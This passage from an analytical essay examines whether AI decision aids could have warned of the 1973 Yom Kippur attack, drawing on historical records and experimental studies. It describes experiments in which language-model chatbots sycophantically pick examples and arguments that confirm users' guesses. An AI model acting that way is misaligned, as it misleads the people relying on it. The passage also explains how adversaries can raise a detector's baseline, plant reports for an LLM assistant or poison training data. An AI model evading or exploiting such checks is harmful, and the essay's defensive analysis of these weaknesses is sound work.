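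However, richer data would not supply more examples of surprise attacks to learn from. Bazzi and colleagues had unusually good data, and it did not solve their problem. The most reliable use for current forecasting models is therefore a modest one, using news to identify quiet countries that may deserve more attention this year. Balakrishnan and colleagues had this use in mind when they wrote of tinder and kindling. An agency can then send people and sensors to those countries to look for evidence of an actual plan.

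Even that use depends on Mueller and Rauh's stated assumption that a model's past performance is a guide to its future performance, which is realistic only if the forecasts do not change what people do. Most of the governments and rebels in their data did not know anyone was scoring them. A state planning a surprise attack may well suspect that its victim uses such a model, and may try to influence the model's inputs.

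## Whether an adversary can teach an aid to expect quiet

An adversary can mislead a model by carrying out real activity, such as large military exercises, until the model classifies that activity as normal. This doesn't require breaking into the model or forging anything. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Israeli and American analysts came to see Egyptian exercises as normal, and a detector that keeps updating its baseline has the same weakness.

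Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, while Syrian forces attacked the Golan Heights. Israel's director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, had announced at about 4.30 that morning that war would begin at 6 p.m. that day.

### What Israel thought Egypt was waiting for

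The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, put much of the blame on the conception that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

This belief had good grounds. Gawrych (1996), in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army study, recounts that Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground in the June 1967 war. After that, advancing across open desert without air cover seemed suicidal. Most of Egypt's senior commanders also opposed an early war. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that the air force still could not challenge Israel's. Egyptian army studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the canal.

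President Anwar Sadat wanted a smaller war, in which Egypt would cross the canal, inflict heavy losses and so push the United States to work for the return of Sinai. He dismissed Sadiq in October 1972 for resisting the idea. Troops who advanced only a few kilometres could shelter under their own anti-aircraft missiles, so Egypt no longer needed the bombers that Israeli intelligence was waiting for.

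According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira told a meeting that month that some steps on the Egyptian front looked like preparations for war. He called opening fire "an illogical act" for Egypt and thought it very unlikely, although he added that logic did not always work in the region.

### The alert of spring 1973

In April and May 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt intended to attack, and Egyptian forces gathered near the Suez Canal. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, expected war, but military intelligence did not. The army moved supply depots closer to the front and revised its plans, but Egypt did not attack then.

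The usual view is that the false alarm mainly damaged the reputation of those who had raised it. In the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays on declassified documents, Harold Ford writes that the outcome made the sceptical intelligence officers more credible. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* reports similar testimony from an officer named Bendman, who said intelligence had correctly judged the May build-up to be an exercise, against the opinion of some more senior officers. This gave analysts confidence when they saw a similar build-up in the autumn, he said, although one correct forecast of peace was a weak reason for it.

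*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes much of this account. Using minutes of government and general staff meetings, the article argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Their concern was the arrival in Egypt of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft, which met the conception's condition for war. The government told the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer, but officials disregarded the directive when the time came.

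If the article is right, the false alarm mattered less than people usually suppose, and the analysts made the stranger mistake of going back to assuming that Egypt would wait after they had named the condition for war and seen Egypt meet it. Even simple software could have helped by continuing to display the condition as met until someone gave a reason to change the status.

### One more exercise

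Egypt had held large spring and autumn manoeuvres since 1968, so another in autumn 1973 was no surprise. The Agranat Commission found that the forces at the front were "without precedent" in size and in the way they faced. Israeli intelligence nevertheless explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like past ones and the Syrian deployment as defensive. On 1 and 3 October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer in Southern Command, gave his superior documents that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. On 5 October the intelligence branch still considered the probability of war low, or even "lower than low".

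American analysts used the same explanation. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes a CIA bulletin of 5 October in which they described the Egyptian activity as perhaps "more realistic than previous exercises" but not as preparation for an offensive. Egypt had also put its air force on alert, which might have counted against the exercise theory, but in a US daily briefing of the same date, which Tablet quotes, the analysts suggested that this was in case Israel reacted to the exercise.

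The CIA had even received a description of the cover story. According to a mid-September report, senior Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation in which their forces would move "under the guise of training". Another report, dated 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front.

It is uncertain how much of the pattern Egypt created on purpose. Ford believes that Sadat staged the May scare and then more troop concentrations to make the Israelis less watchful. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, describes a deception plan meant to keep the preparations secret, but much of the Egyptian record is closed to historians. The exercises may also have been real training, since the army had to prepare to cross a canal under fire. In either case, they would change what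 an observer considered normal.

Analysts in both countries noticed that the final build-up was unusually large, but past exercises gave them an innocent explanation for it. An automatic alert would therefore probably have changed little, as in Cuba in 1962.

### How the same exercises would affect a detector

An anomaly detector could do worse than the analysts, because it might not flag the build-up at all. Suppose it receives a monthly figure for military activity near a border and raises an alarm when the figure is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous 12 months. (The standard deviation measures how widely the figures spread around their mean.) Ordinary months average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the alarm level is 130.

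The adversary then starts holding month-long exercises that raise activity to about 150. If the exercise months vary as much as the ordinary ones, the detector's baseline changes as follows.

| Exercise months in the past year | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 130 |
| 1 | 104 | 17 | 155 |
| 2 | 108 | 21 | 172 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 24 | 184 |
| 4 | 117 | 26 | 193.5 |

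The first exercise sets off the alarm, and analysts investigate and find nothing more than an exercise. The second does not set it off, because the alarm level has risen to 155. After four exercises, the adversary builds up for a real attack and activity reaches 180. This is eight standard deviations above the old normal but only about two and a half above the new one, so the alarm does not go off.

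Most of the rise in the alarm level comes from the wider spread of the figures. The mean increases by only 17, but the margin of three standard deviations increases from 30 to 77. With a mixture of quiet and busy months in its data, the detector flags almost nothing, even though the adversary has sent no false data.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can calculate the baseline once, from a period before the exercises, and keep it fixed. With the alarm level fixed at 130, the detector would catch the build-up to 180, but it would also raise a false alarm for each of the four exercises. If the adversary's army grew permanently, the alarm might sound every month until someone reset the baseline. That person would have to judge whether the growth was innocent, which the detector was supposed to help them do.

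Researchers who study gradual change in data often use such a fixed reference. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests detectors that compare a model's recent prediction errors with its errors before the change began. Some versions raise an alarm only when the errors stay high for several steps in a row, up to 20. A version that reacts to a single step produces many false alarms even before anything has changed. A warning staff that waited for several high readings would need daily or hourly data, because waiting for five high months in a row would be far too slow.

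Another remedy is to use several time windows at once. If the detector in the example also used a five-year window containing the same four exercise months, that window's alarm level would be about 151. The build-up to 180 would easily exceed it, and the average exercise would fall just short. A window containing only the four exercise months would have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, so the build-up would just reach its alarm level of 180. But each extra window can raise its own false alarms, and a patient adversary can raise the alarm level of even the long window. If the adversary held exercises for three months of every year for five years, that level would rise to 184, and the build-up would not trigger an alarm there.

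The detector could also monitor signs that an adversary cannot easily fake. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) describes a possible example from 1973. By September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had concluded that Egypt would attack in early October. Part of its evidence was a change in how the Egyptian army protected its communications. The NSA also learned that a foreign power, almost certainly the Soviet Union, had become concerned about its citizens in Egypt. Egypt could hold a larger exercise whenever it liked, but it did not control another government's concern for its citizens.

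Most of the NSA's reports from that time are still secret, and Keeley relies largely on histories the agency wrote after events had proved it right. Even so, the case shows that such indicators can be hard for analysts to interpret. Keeley thinks the technical evidence was too arcane for the CIA's analysts, who took whatever the NSA sent as more evidence of an exercise. An aid that flagged the change would also have had to explain why the change was unusual for an exercise.

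Actions that require sacrifice can mislead too. In 1972 Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers, and Israeli leaders concluded that Egypt had weakened itself. Gawrych attributes the expulsion mainly to Sadat's wish to move closer to Washington. The Soviet Union resumed military aid early in 1973, in greater quantities than before, but Israeli leaders continued to believe Egypt was weak.

### Tracking capability and intention separately

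In the conception, Israeli intelligence confused what Egypt could do with what it wanted to do. It took Egypt's lack of long-range aircraft as evidence that Sadat did not intend to fight, then used that belief to dismiss an army visibly in position to cross the canal.

An aid could give each question its own score. The capability score would estimate what the forces at the front could do within, say, two days. Past exercises should not lower it, because a division beside a canal with bridging equipment can cross it no matter how many earlier exercises ended without a crossing. The Agranat Commission reasoned similarly. It concluded that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war, simply to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the enemy's, and that by 5 October he should have recommended an extensive one, even if the enemy's intentions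 were still unclear.

Following this advice is expensive, because reservists leave their jobs when the army calls them up, and an adversary that knows the rule can trigger it repeatedly with exercises. Israel would have had to decide which limited measures it could afford to take every spring and autumn.

Judging intention requires different evidence. In May 1973 the US State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that there was a "better than even bet" of war by autumn, as the National Security Archive reports. It reasoned that Sadat would fight to make the great powers intervene diplomatically, without needing a military victory, which was close to his plan. Yet by 30 September, according to the CIA collection, the same bureau considered an attack in the near future "dubious", although Sadat still had the same reasons for war. If the bureau had kept a running record of its judgments about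 his intentions, with a reason for every change, it would at least have had to explain why it had become more optimistic.

### False reports and poisoned data

According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, an Israeli army investigation after the war found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to deterrence, and so also spread many false reports that they feared Israel. These reports worked because they matched what Israelis already believed, as Hamas's apparent restraint did half a century later.

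Planted reports could mislead a language-model assistant in a similar way. If an adversary places one false story with a few news outlets and others copy it, the assistant may find dozens of articles and treat them as independent confirmation. Waltzman and Szayna (2019) point out in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that outsiders can deceive a learning system merely by controlling what it observes. Their example is an image program that mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after someone rotated the gun in the scene. False radio messages could likewise make activity at a base look normal to an anomaly detector after the troops had left.

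False material can have a much longer effect if it enters the data a model learns from. Researchers call this data poisoning. An adversary might publish large amounts of text, hoping developers will train a language model on it, or feed gradually changing signals to a detector that updates itself. An agency can protect itself by training only on material it has checked, but the aid then loses some of the breadth that made it attractive.

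Experiments on computer security suggest that poisoning a self-updating detector has limits. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines a detector that calculates the centre of ordinary network traffic and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can send slightly unusual traffic, wait for the centre to move, and repeat. But as the centre moves, the detector starts to flag harmless traffic on the opposite side. The study shows that operators can limit the movement by testing the detector on harmless data and switching off updates when false alarms exceed a set rate.

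*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tests a different detector, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals and flags those it reproduces badly. The attackers hid small attacks by moving in steps from the normal signal towards the attack signal. They could not hide larger attacks on artificial signals without setting off an alert, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample used as a check.

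These results are encouraging, but they transfer poorly to a border. The limit in the first study depends on the attacker's share of traffic, which may be small on a computer network, but Egypt produced almost all the activity on its side of the Suez Canal. The false-alarm check would also have failed in the monthly example, because each exercise raised the alarm level and made harmless months even less likely to exceed it. A better check would be to give the detector an artificial build-up every month and see whether it still raised the alarm.

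### Are many sources harder to fool than one theory?

Supporters of decision aids argue, reasonably, that software would have been harder to deceive. The Egyptians studied a few Israeli officials, whose theory was public knowledge, and told them what they wanted to hear. To deceive software that monitored satellite images, radio traffic, purchases and the movements of foreigners, they would have had to keep all of these consistent with one another, because a single contradiction might have exposed the plan.

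The events of 1973 give this some support. According to Keeley, the NSA sent an average of 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, and few analysts had time to read more than a small part of them. Software could have processed them all and compared them with records of earlier exercises.

But a real exercise is consistent across all sources without any effort by the deceiver. Colonel John Davies, a British analyst whom Keeley cites, noticed so much communication between Egypt and the Soviet Union in early October that he was convinced it was genuine and an attack was imminent. He was right about both, although heavy traffic alone showed only that something large was happening.

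Most of the people involved also believed the cover story. On 4 October at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know they were about to attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. If Israel had overheard ten officers chosen at random, there would have been about an even chance that none of them knew. With 50 officers, the chance would have fallen below 3 per cent. More coverage would have helped, but the officers who knew were probably senior and careful in what they said. Even if Israel had overheard a few of them, it would also have overheard dozens of officers sincerely discussing an exercise, so a program that summarised the majority view would have reported an exercise.

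The number of separate sources can also be smaller than it seems. Ford writes that American intelligence relied heavily on Israeli data and judgements, so agreement between the two countries was weak confirmation. The Agranat Commission found that only one body in Israel produced intelligence assessments. Israel later tried to remedy this weakness with measures such as a devil's-advocate office.

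People also decide which sources a machine can use. Israel had special listening devices in Egypt that might have revealed more. In the week before the war, Colonel Menachem Digli asked Zeira several times a day to switch them on, and Zeira kept refusing, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. An aid connected to those devices would have received nothing from them. It would have needed to report missing coverage rather than a lack of activity, as with the unphotographed west of Cuba.

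## Whether an aid corrects or hardens an analyst's belief

In October 1973 Israeli and American analysts had an innocent explanation for almost everything the Egyptian army did. A decision aid might have led them to doubt that explanation, but it could also have strengthened their belief in four ways. The analysts might have followed a reassuring output despite their own doubts, or taken the lack of an alert as a sign of calm. A language-model assistant might have produced an answer supporting their explanation because they had included it in their question. An aid that drew on their own reports might have presented their opinion as if it came from another source. Researchers have tested most of these effects in experiments, though seldom with intelligence staff.

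### Following an aid and ignoring it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In 2022, after five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

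People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had done well during practice changed their answers less often. Some of the changes were corrections, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

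Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public had identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

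The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45 per cent of the same rounds, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine had an AI adviser, so the 236 cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with an adviser. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, it counts cadets as rejecting good advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

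Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports simulations of decisions to use lethal force, which suggest that people may sometimes give an aid's data no weight.

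These studies offer little support for the hope that the Israeli officer who called a colleague's warning imaginary in 2023 would have believed the same warning from software. The Israeli participants trusted people more than machines. The cadets hardly distinguished between the two, changing their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice. Testing influenced them more, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. However, choosing targets is a different task from warning, and an officer who would not order a strike on a machine's advice might still use it to put a garrison on alert.

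### Silence as reassurance

In these experiments the aid always gave an opinion, but an aid may give none before a surprise attack. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Their design could test only errors of commission. Errors of omission probably matter more for warning, since analysts get no alert whether the detector has missed the preparations for an attack or there are none to detect.

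The more attacks an aid would miss, the less its silence should reassure an analyst. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of attack, and the aid raises a false alarm in one in ten weeks without an attack. If it detects 95 per cent of attacks, a week without an alert should lower the chance to about 1.4 per cent. If it detects only 20 per cent of attacks of a new kind, the chance should fall only to about 18 per cent. The analyst sees the same blank screen in both cases. A developer may have measured the 95 per cent rate on familiar kinds of attack, but nobody has data on enough surprise attacks to measure the rate for new kinds well.

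### A model that agrees with the question

Sycophancy can mislead an analyst even when everything the assistant writes is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of a classic experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits one's beliefs. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule, stated how likely it was to be right, and received another three numbers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

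The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people propose something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits the true rule but cannot expose the mistake, whereas 2, 8, 14 would. The researchers told some of the chatbots how to choose examples and left others with their default behaviour.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
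|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen even when the user is unbiased. If the examples had been drawn at random from all even numbers, several in a row that went up by two would have been strong evidence for that rule. A perfectly rational user who wrongly assumed the examples were random would therefore become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Similarly, an analyst in 1973 who asked for evidence that the Egyptians were holding an exercise could have received dozens of accurate reports about earlier exercises.

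A much broader experiment had a more encouraging result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and updating a probability after new evidence. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63 per cent more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

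Among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. If the chatbot had hardened their opinions, they would have ended further apart. It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

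The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could contribute. In the number game, the only useful information was in the examples, and the chatbot chose them to suit the user. In the other tasks it could also supply facts, calculations and objections that the person had not considered, and the groups came closer together when it offered more facts and opposing arguments. Strategic warning involves both situations. An assistant in 1973 could have usefully challenged the Israeli conception by explaining how an army might cross a canal without long-range bombers. But it could not have known whether Sadat had decided to fight, and on that question it could mostly have rearranged the reports the analysts already had.

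Language models also differ greatly in how much confirmation bias affects them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that can search for information and found that the bias changed results by more than 40 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6 and by 15 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no detectable effect in Claude Opus 5. An agency cannot assume that the most capable model will be among the least affected. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach the right conclusion from its ability to keep to it under pressure. Most benchmarks measure only the first, so an agency that relies on benchmark scores could choose a model that gives way easily.

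It is also unclear whether users would notice the problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful. But in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of personal quarrels, people who received sycophantic replies became surer they were in the right and trusted the AI more. That experiment compared sycophantic AI with AI designed to be the opposite, so it does not show how people would have felt without AI.

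### When the aid repeats the analyst's own evidence

Even an aid that does not adjust its output to please the analyst can harden the analyst's belief if it relies on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 4, then reads reports that are five times as likely to appear if no attack is coming. This divides the odds by five, to 1 to 20, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. An aid given the same reports also rates an attack as unlikely. If the analyst treats this as independent evidence and divides by five again, the odds become 1 to 100 and the chance falls to about 1 per cent, even though the aid has added no new evidence.

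The error is harder to spot when the aid also has new evidence. Suppose it has found one more report, of a type that is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if none is. The analyst should multiply the odds of 1 to 20 by three, which raises the chance of an attack to 13 per cent. But the aid gives only its overall conclusion, which still points towards peace because the old reports outweigh the new one.

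| What the analyst counts | Odds of attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The old reports once | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| The old reports twice | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| The old reports once and the new report | 3 to 20 | 13.0% |
| The old reports twice and the new report | 3 to 100 | 2.9% |

An analyst who counts the old reports twice lowers the estimate from 4.8 to 2.9 per cent, when the new report should have raised it to 13 per cent. The aid had useful information, but the analyst would have done better without the aid. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. When the overlap is small, the AI still helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong one improves them. When it is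 large, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone than to combine them in this way.

Their model also suggests that when an AI can draw on only a fixed pool of sources, improving it leaves the share of its information that the person already has about the same. An agency that gives a stronger language model the same reports may therefore still have much of the problem. Giving the aid sources that the analysts have not read would help more, as would having it list the reports behind its conclusion and mark the ones they have already used.

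Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average, though it did improve when they received more background information about the case. The radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew, but they also gave the predictions too little weight.

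Those two errors partly cancel out when the aid repeats old evidence. If the analyst in the example gave the repeated reports only half their proper weight, they would divide the odds by the square root of five instead of by five, and the chance would fall to about 2.2 per cent rather than 1 per cent. But underweighting does harm when the aid reports new evidence, because the same analyst would also discount a correct alert.

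### When an aid confirms a mistake

Medical researchers have tested more directly whether experts favour an aid that agrees with them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts estimated again with an AI's figure in front of them. They gave more weight to the AI when its figure was close to their own earlier estimate, even if that estimate was wrong, and they became more confident. The AI may not have caused all of this agreement, because an expert who ignored it and repeated the first estimate would also end up close to a matching figure.

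Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of repeated ear infections. Hardly any doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Strategic warning carries a similar danger, because the analysts and the aid may both have learned from the same quiet years and so make the same mistake.

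An experiment with much more data found little hardening. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21 and could revise their estimates, which gave 60,252 pairs of estimates. When the prediction agreed with someone who was already nearly certain, the estimate hardly moved. On average, people who had put the chance at about 31 per cent or less did not lower it further when the AI predicted "under 21". Estimates changed most when the prediction contradicted someone who had been nearly certain.

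If analysts behaved in the same way, an aid that agreed with an estimate of 5 per cent would leave it near 5 per cent, and double counting would do less harm than in the example. An aid that disagreed could change their minds. But *What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews experiments in which advice that agreed with people made them surer of their judgement even when the judgement barely changed. An analyst who stays at 5 per cent but becomes surer of it may see less reason to ask for another reconnaissance flight.

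The participants also had little reason to defend their guesses about strangers' ages. In another of the reviewed studies, mental-health professionals and students diagnosed a case themselves before seeing an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. An intelligence officer who has briefed ministers on an estimate for months has a stronger reason to resist contradiction.

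### Forecasters with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) provides the most relevant evidence that an aid can improve judgements about the future. In the study, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. One group could consult a language model instructed to forecast well. A second group's model was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. The first two groups were both 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group.

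The deliberately flawed adviser helped a surprising amount. People may have used its facts and arguments while discounting its conclusions, much as Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants allowed for flattery. The comparison between the two advisers depends heavily on one of the six questions, which had an extreme effect. Without that question, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent. The models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's, so a current assistant might help more. But like other average scores, these figures do not show how well people would forecast a surprise attack.

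### What makes the difference

An aid is most likely to correct a belief when it has information or arguments that its user lacks. How the aid presents its conclusions also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of showing an AI's assistance to people who were labelling items. When the AI was wrong, showing its judgement with its evidence and reasoning roughly halved people's odds of choosing the right label, compared with no help. Showing its judgement with a confidence figure reduced the odds by about 30 per cent. Showing only the judgement or only the evidence caused no statistically significant harm in these cases, though people still did slightly worse than without help.

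In the Israeli experiment, explanations overcame participants' unwillingness to use the aid. The two results are compatible, because a good explanation makes people trust an aid more whether the aid is right or wrong. Before a surprise attack, an aid might give a very good explanation for a wrong verdict. It could list every earlier exercise that ended peacefully, as the analysts did in 1973. It may therefore be safer for an aid to show the unusual reports first and hold back its overall verdict until the analyst has considered them.

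Experience with AI seems to help. Horowitz and Kahn's most knowledgeable participants relied on the algorithm less than those with moderate knowledge, and the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. Expertise in the subject helps less reliably. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their own opinion. An analyst who has studied one army for 20 years may likewise find it easy to explain away output that contradicts their view.

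There is less evidence on whether the person or the aid should judge first. In most of the experiments people gave their own answer or leaning first, so there was no comparison with people who saw the aid's answer at once. The pathologists had made their own judgements two weeks earlier and still showed confirmation bias, so judging first does not prevent it. A prior judgement may be most useful as a record that others can check later, and the analyst does not have to reveal it to the assistant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the user was leaning, which gave it something to agree with. An analyst who thinks a set of troop movements is an exercise could instead ask what would best explain them, without mentioning an exercise.

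### From volunteers to analysts in a crisis

Most of these participants were online volunteers who earned a few dollars, and the West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. Participants worked alone, usually for less than an hour, on problems with little personal importance. Analysts work in teams over months, and a superior may already have told a minister the analysts' view. Contradiction is therefore probably less effective for them than for the people who guessed ages. Their training might protect them from some crude errors, as it may have done for the cadets.

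A crisis would also add time pressure, which had mixed effects on the pathologists. When they worked against a timer, as they did on half of the images, they relied on the AI more overall but showed less preference for advice that matched their own view. If analysts reacted in the same way, a good aid could correct them more easily in a crisis, but a bad one could also mislead them more easily. In 1988, however, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner under extreme stress. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

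The greatest difference may be how often the aid is right when it contradicts the user. Half the faces in Kovach and colleagues' experiment were over 21, so the AI's advice was often worth considering when it disagreed with a participant. Attacks are so rare that most alerts contradicting a belief in peace will be wrong. An analyst who has investigated 20 such alerts and found nothing may treat the next one very differently from a volunteer seeing the AI's advice for the first time.

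## Whether aids raise false alarms

Analysts who stop trusting an aid after 20 false alerts may be judging it unfairly, because even an accurate aid raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an adversary attacks about once in 1,000 weeks, and an aid raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 5 per cent of the weeks when no attack is coming. This aid performs much better than the news-based model did for countries long at peace. The table shows its average result over 100,000 weeks.

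| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack follows** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **No attack follows** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms come before an attack, so an alarm is true about 1.8 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

The numerator is the share of weeks with both an attack and an alarm, and the denominator is the share with any alarm, true or false. The alarm is informative because it raises the chance of attack eighteenfold, from 0.1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. But in 20 years the staff would see about 52 false alarms and probably one attack.

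Detecting more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true. If the aid caught every attack, 2.0 per cent of its alarms would be true. Halving the rate of false alarms instead would raise the share to 3.5 per cent. For half of its alarms to be true, the aid could raise false alarms in only about 0.09 per cent of quiet weeks, or roughly once in 21 years.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

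A precaution can make sense even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit and prevents 100 units of damage if an attack comes. The alert is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. When this aid raises an alarm, the chance is 1.8 per cent, so an alert is justified even though about 98 of every 100 will be unnecessary. Over 1,000 weeks the government would spend about 51 units on alerts and save an average of 90. Staying on alert for all 1,000 weeks would cost 1,000 units and save an average of 100.

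The staff could also set a higher threshold. Suppose the aid then catches only 40 per cent of attacks but raises false alarms in just 0.1 per cent of quiet weeks.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90% | 40% |
| False alarms in 20 years | 52 | 1 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 1.8% | 29% |
| Net saving over 1,000 weeks, if an alert saves 100 | 39 | 39 |
| Net saving over 1,000 weeks, if an alert saves 1,000 | 849 | 399 |

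If an alert saves 100 units, the two settings are almost equally good, although an officer would probably find the strict one far more convincing. If an alert saves 1,000, the lenient setting is more than twice as good. A developer therefore cannot work out the right number of false alarms from data on past attacks alone, because it depends on how much damage an attack would do and how much of it an alert would prevent.

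These sums leave out two costs. People may stop responding to the alarms, and the adversary may respond to the alerts.

### How false alarms affect trust

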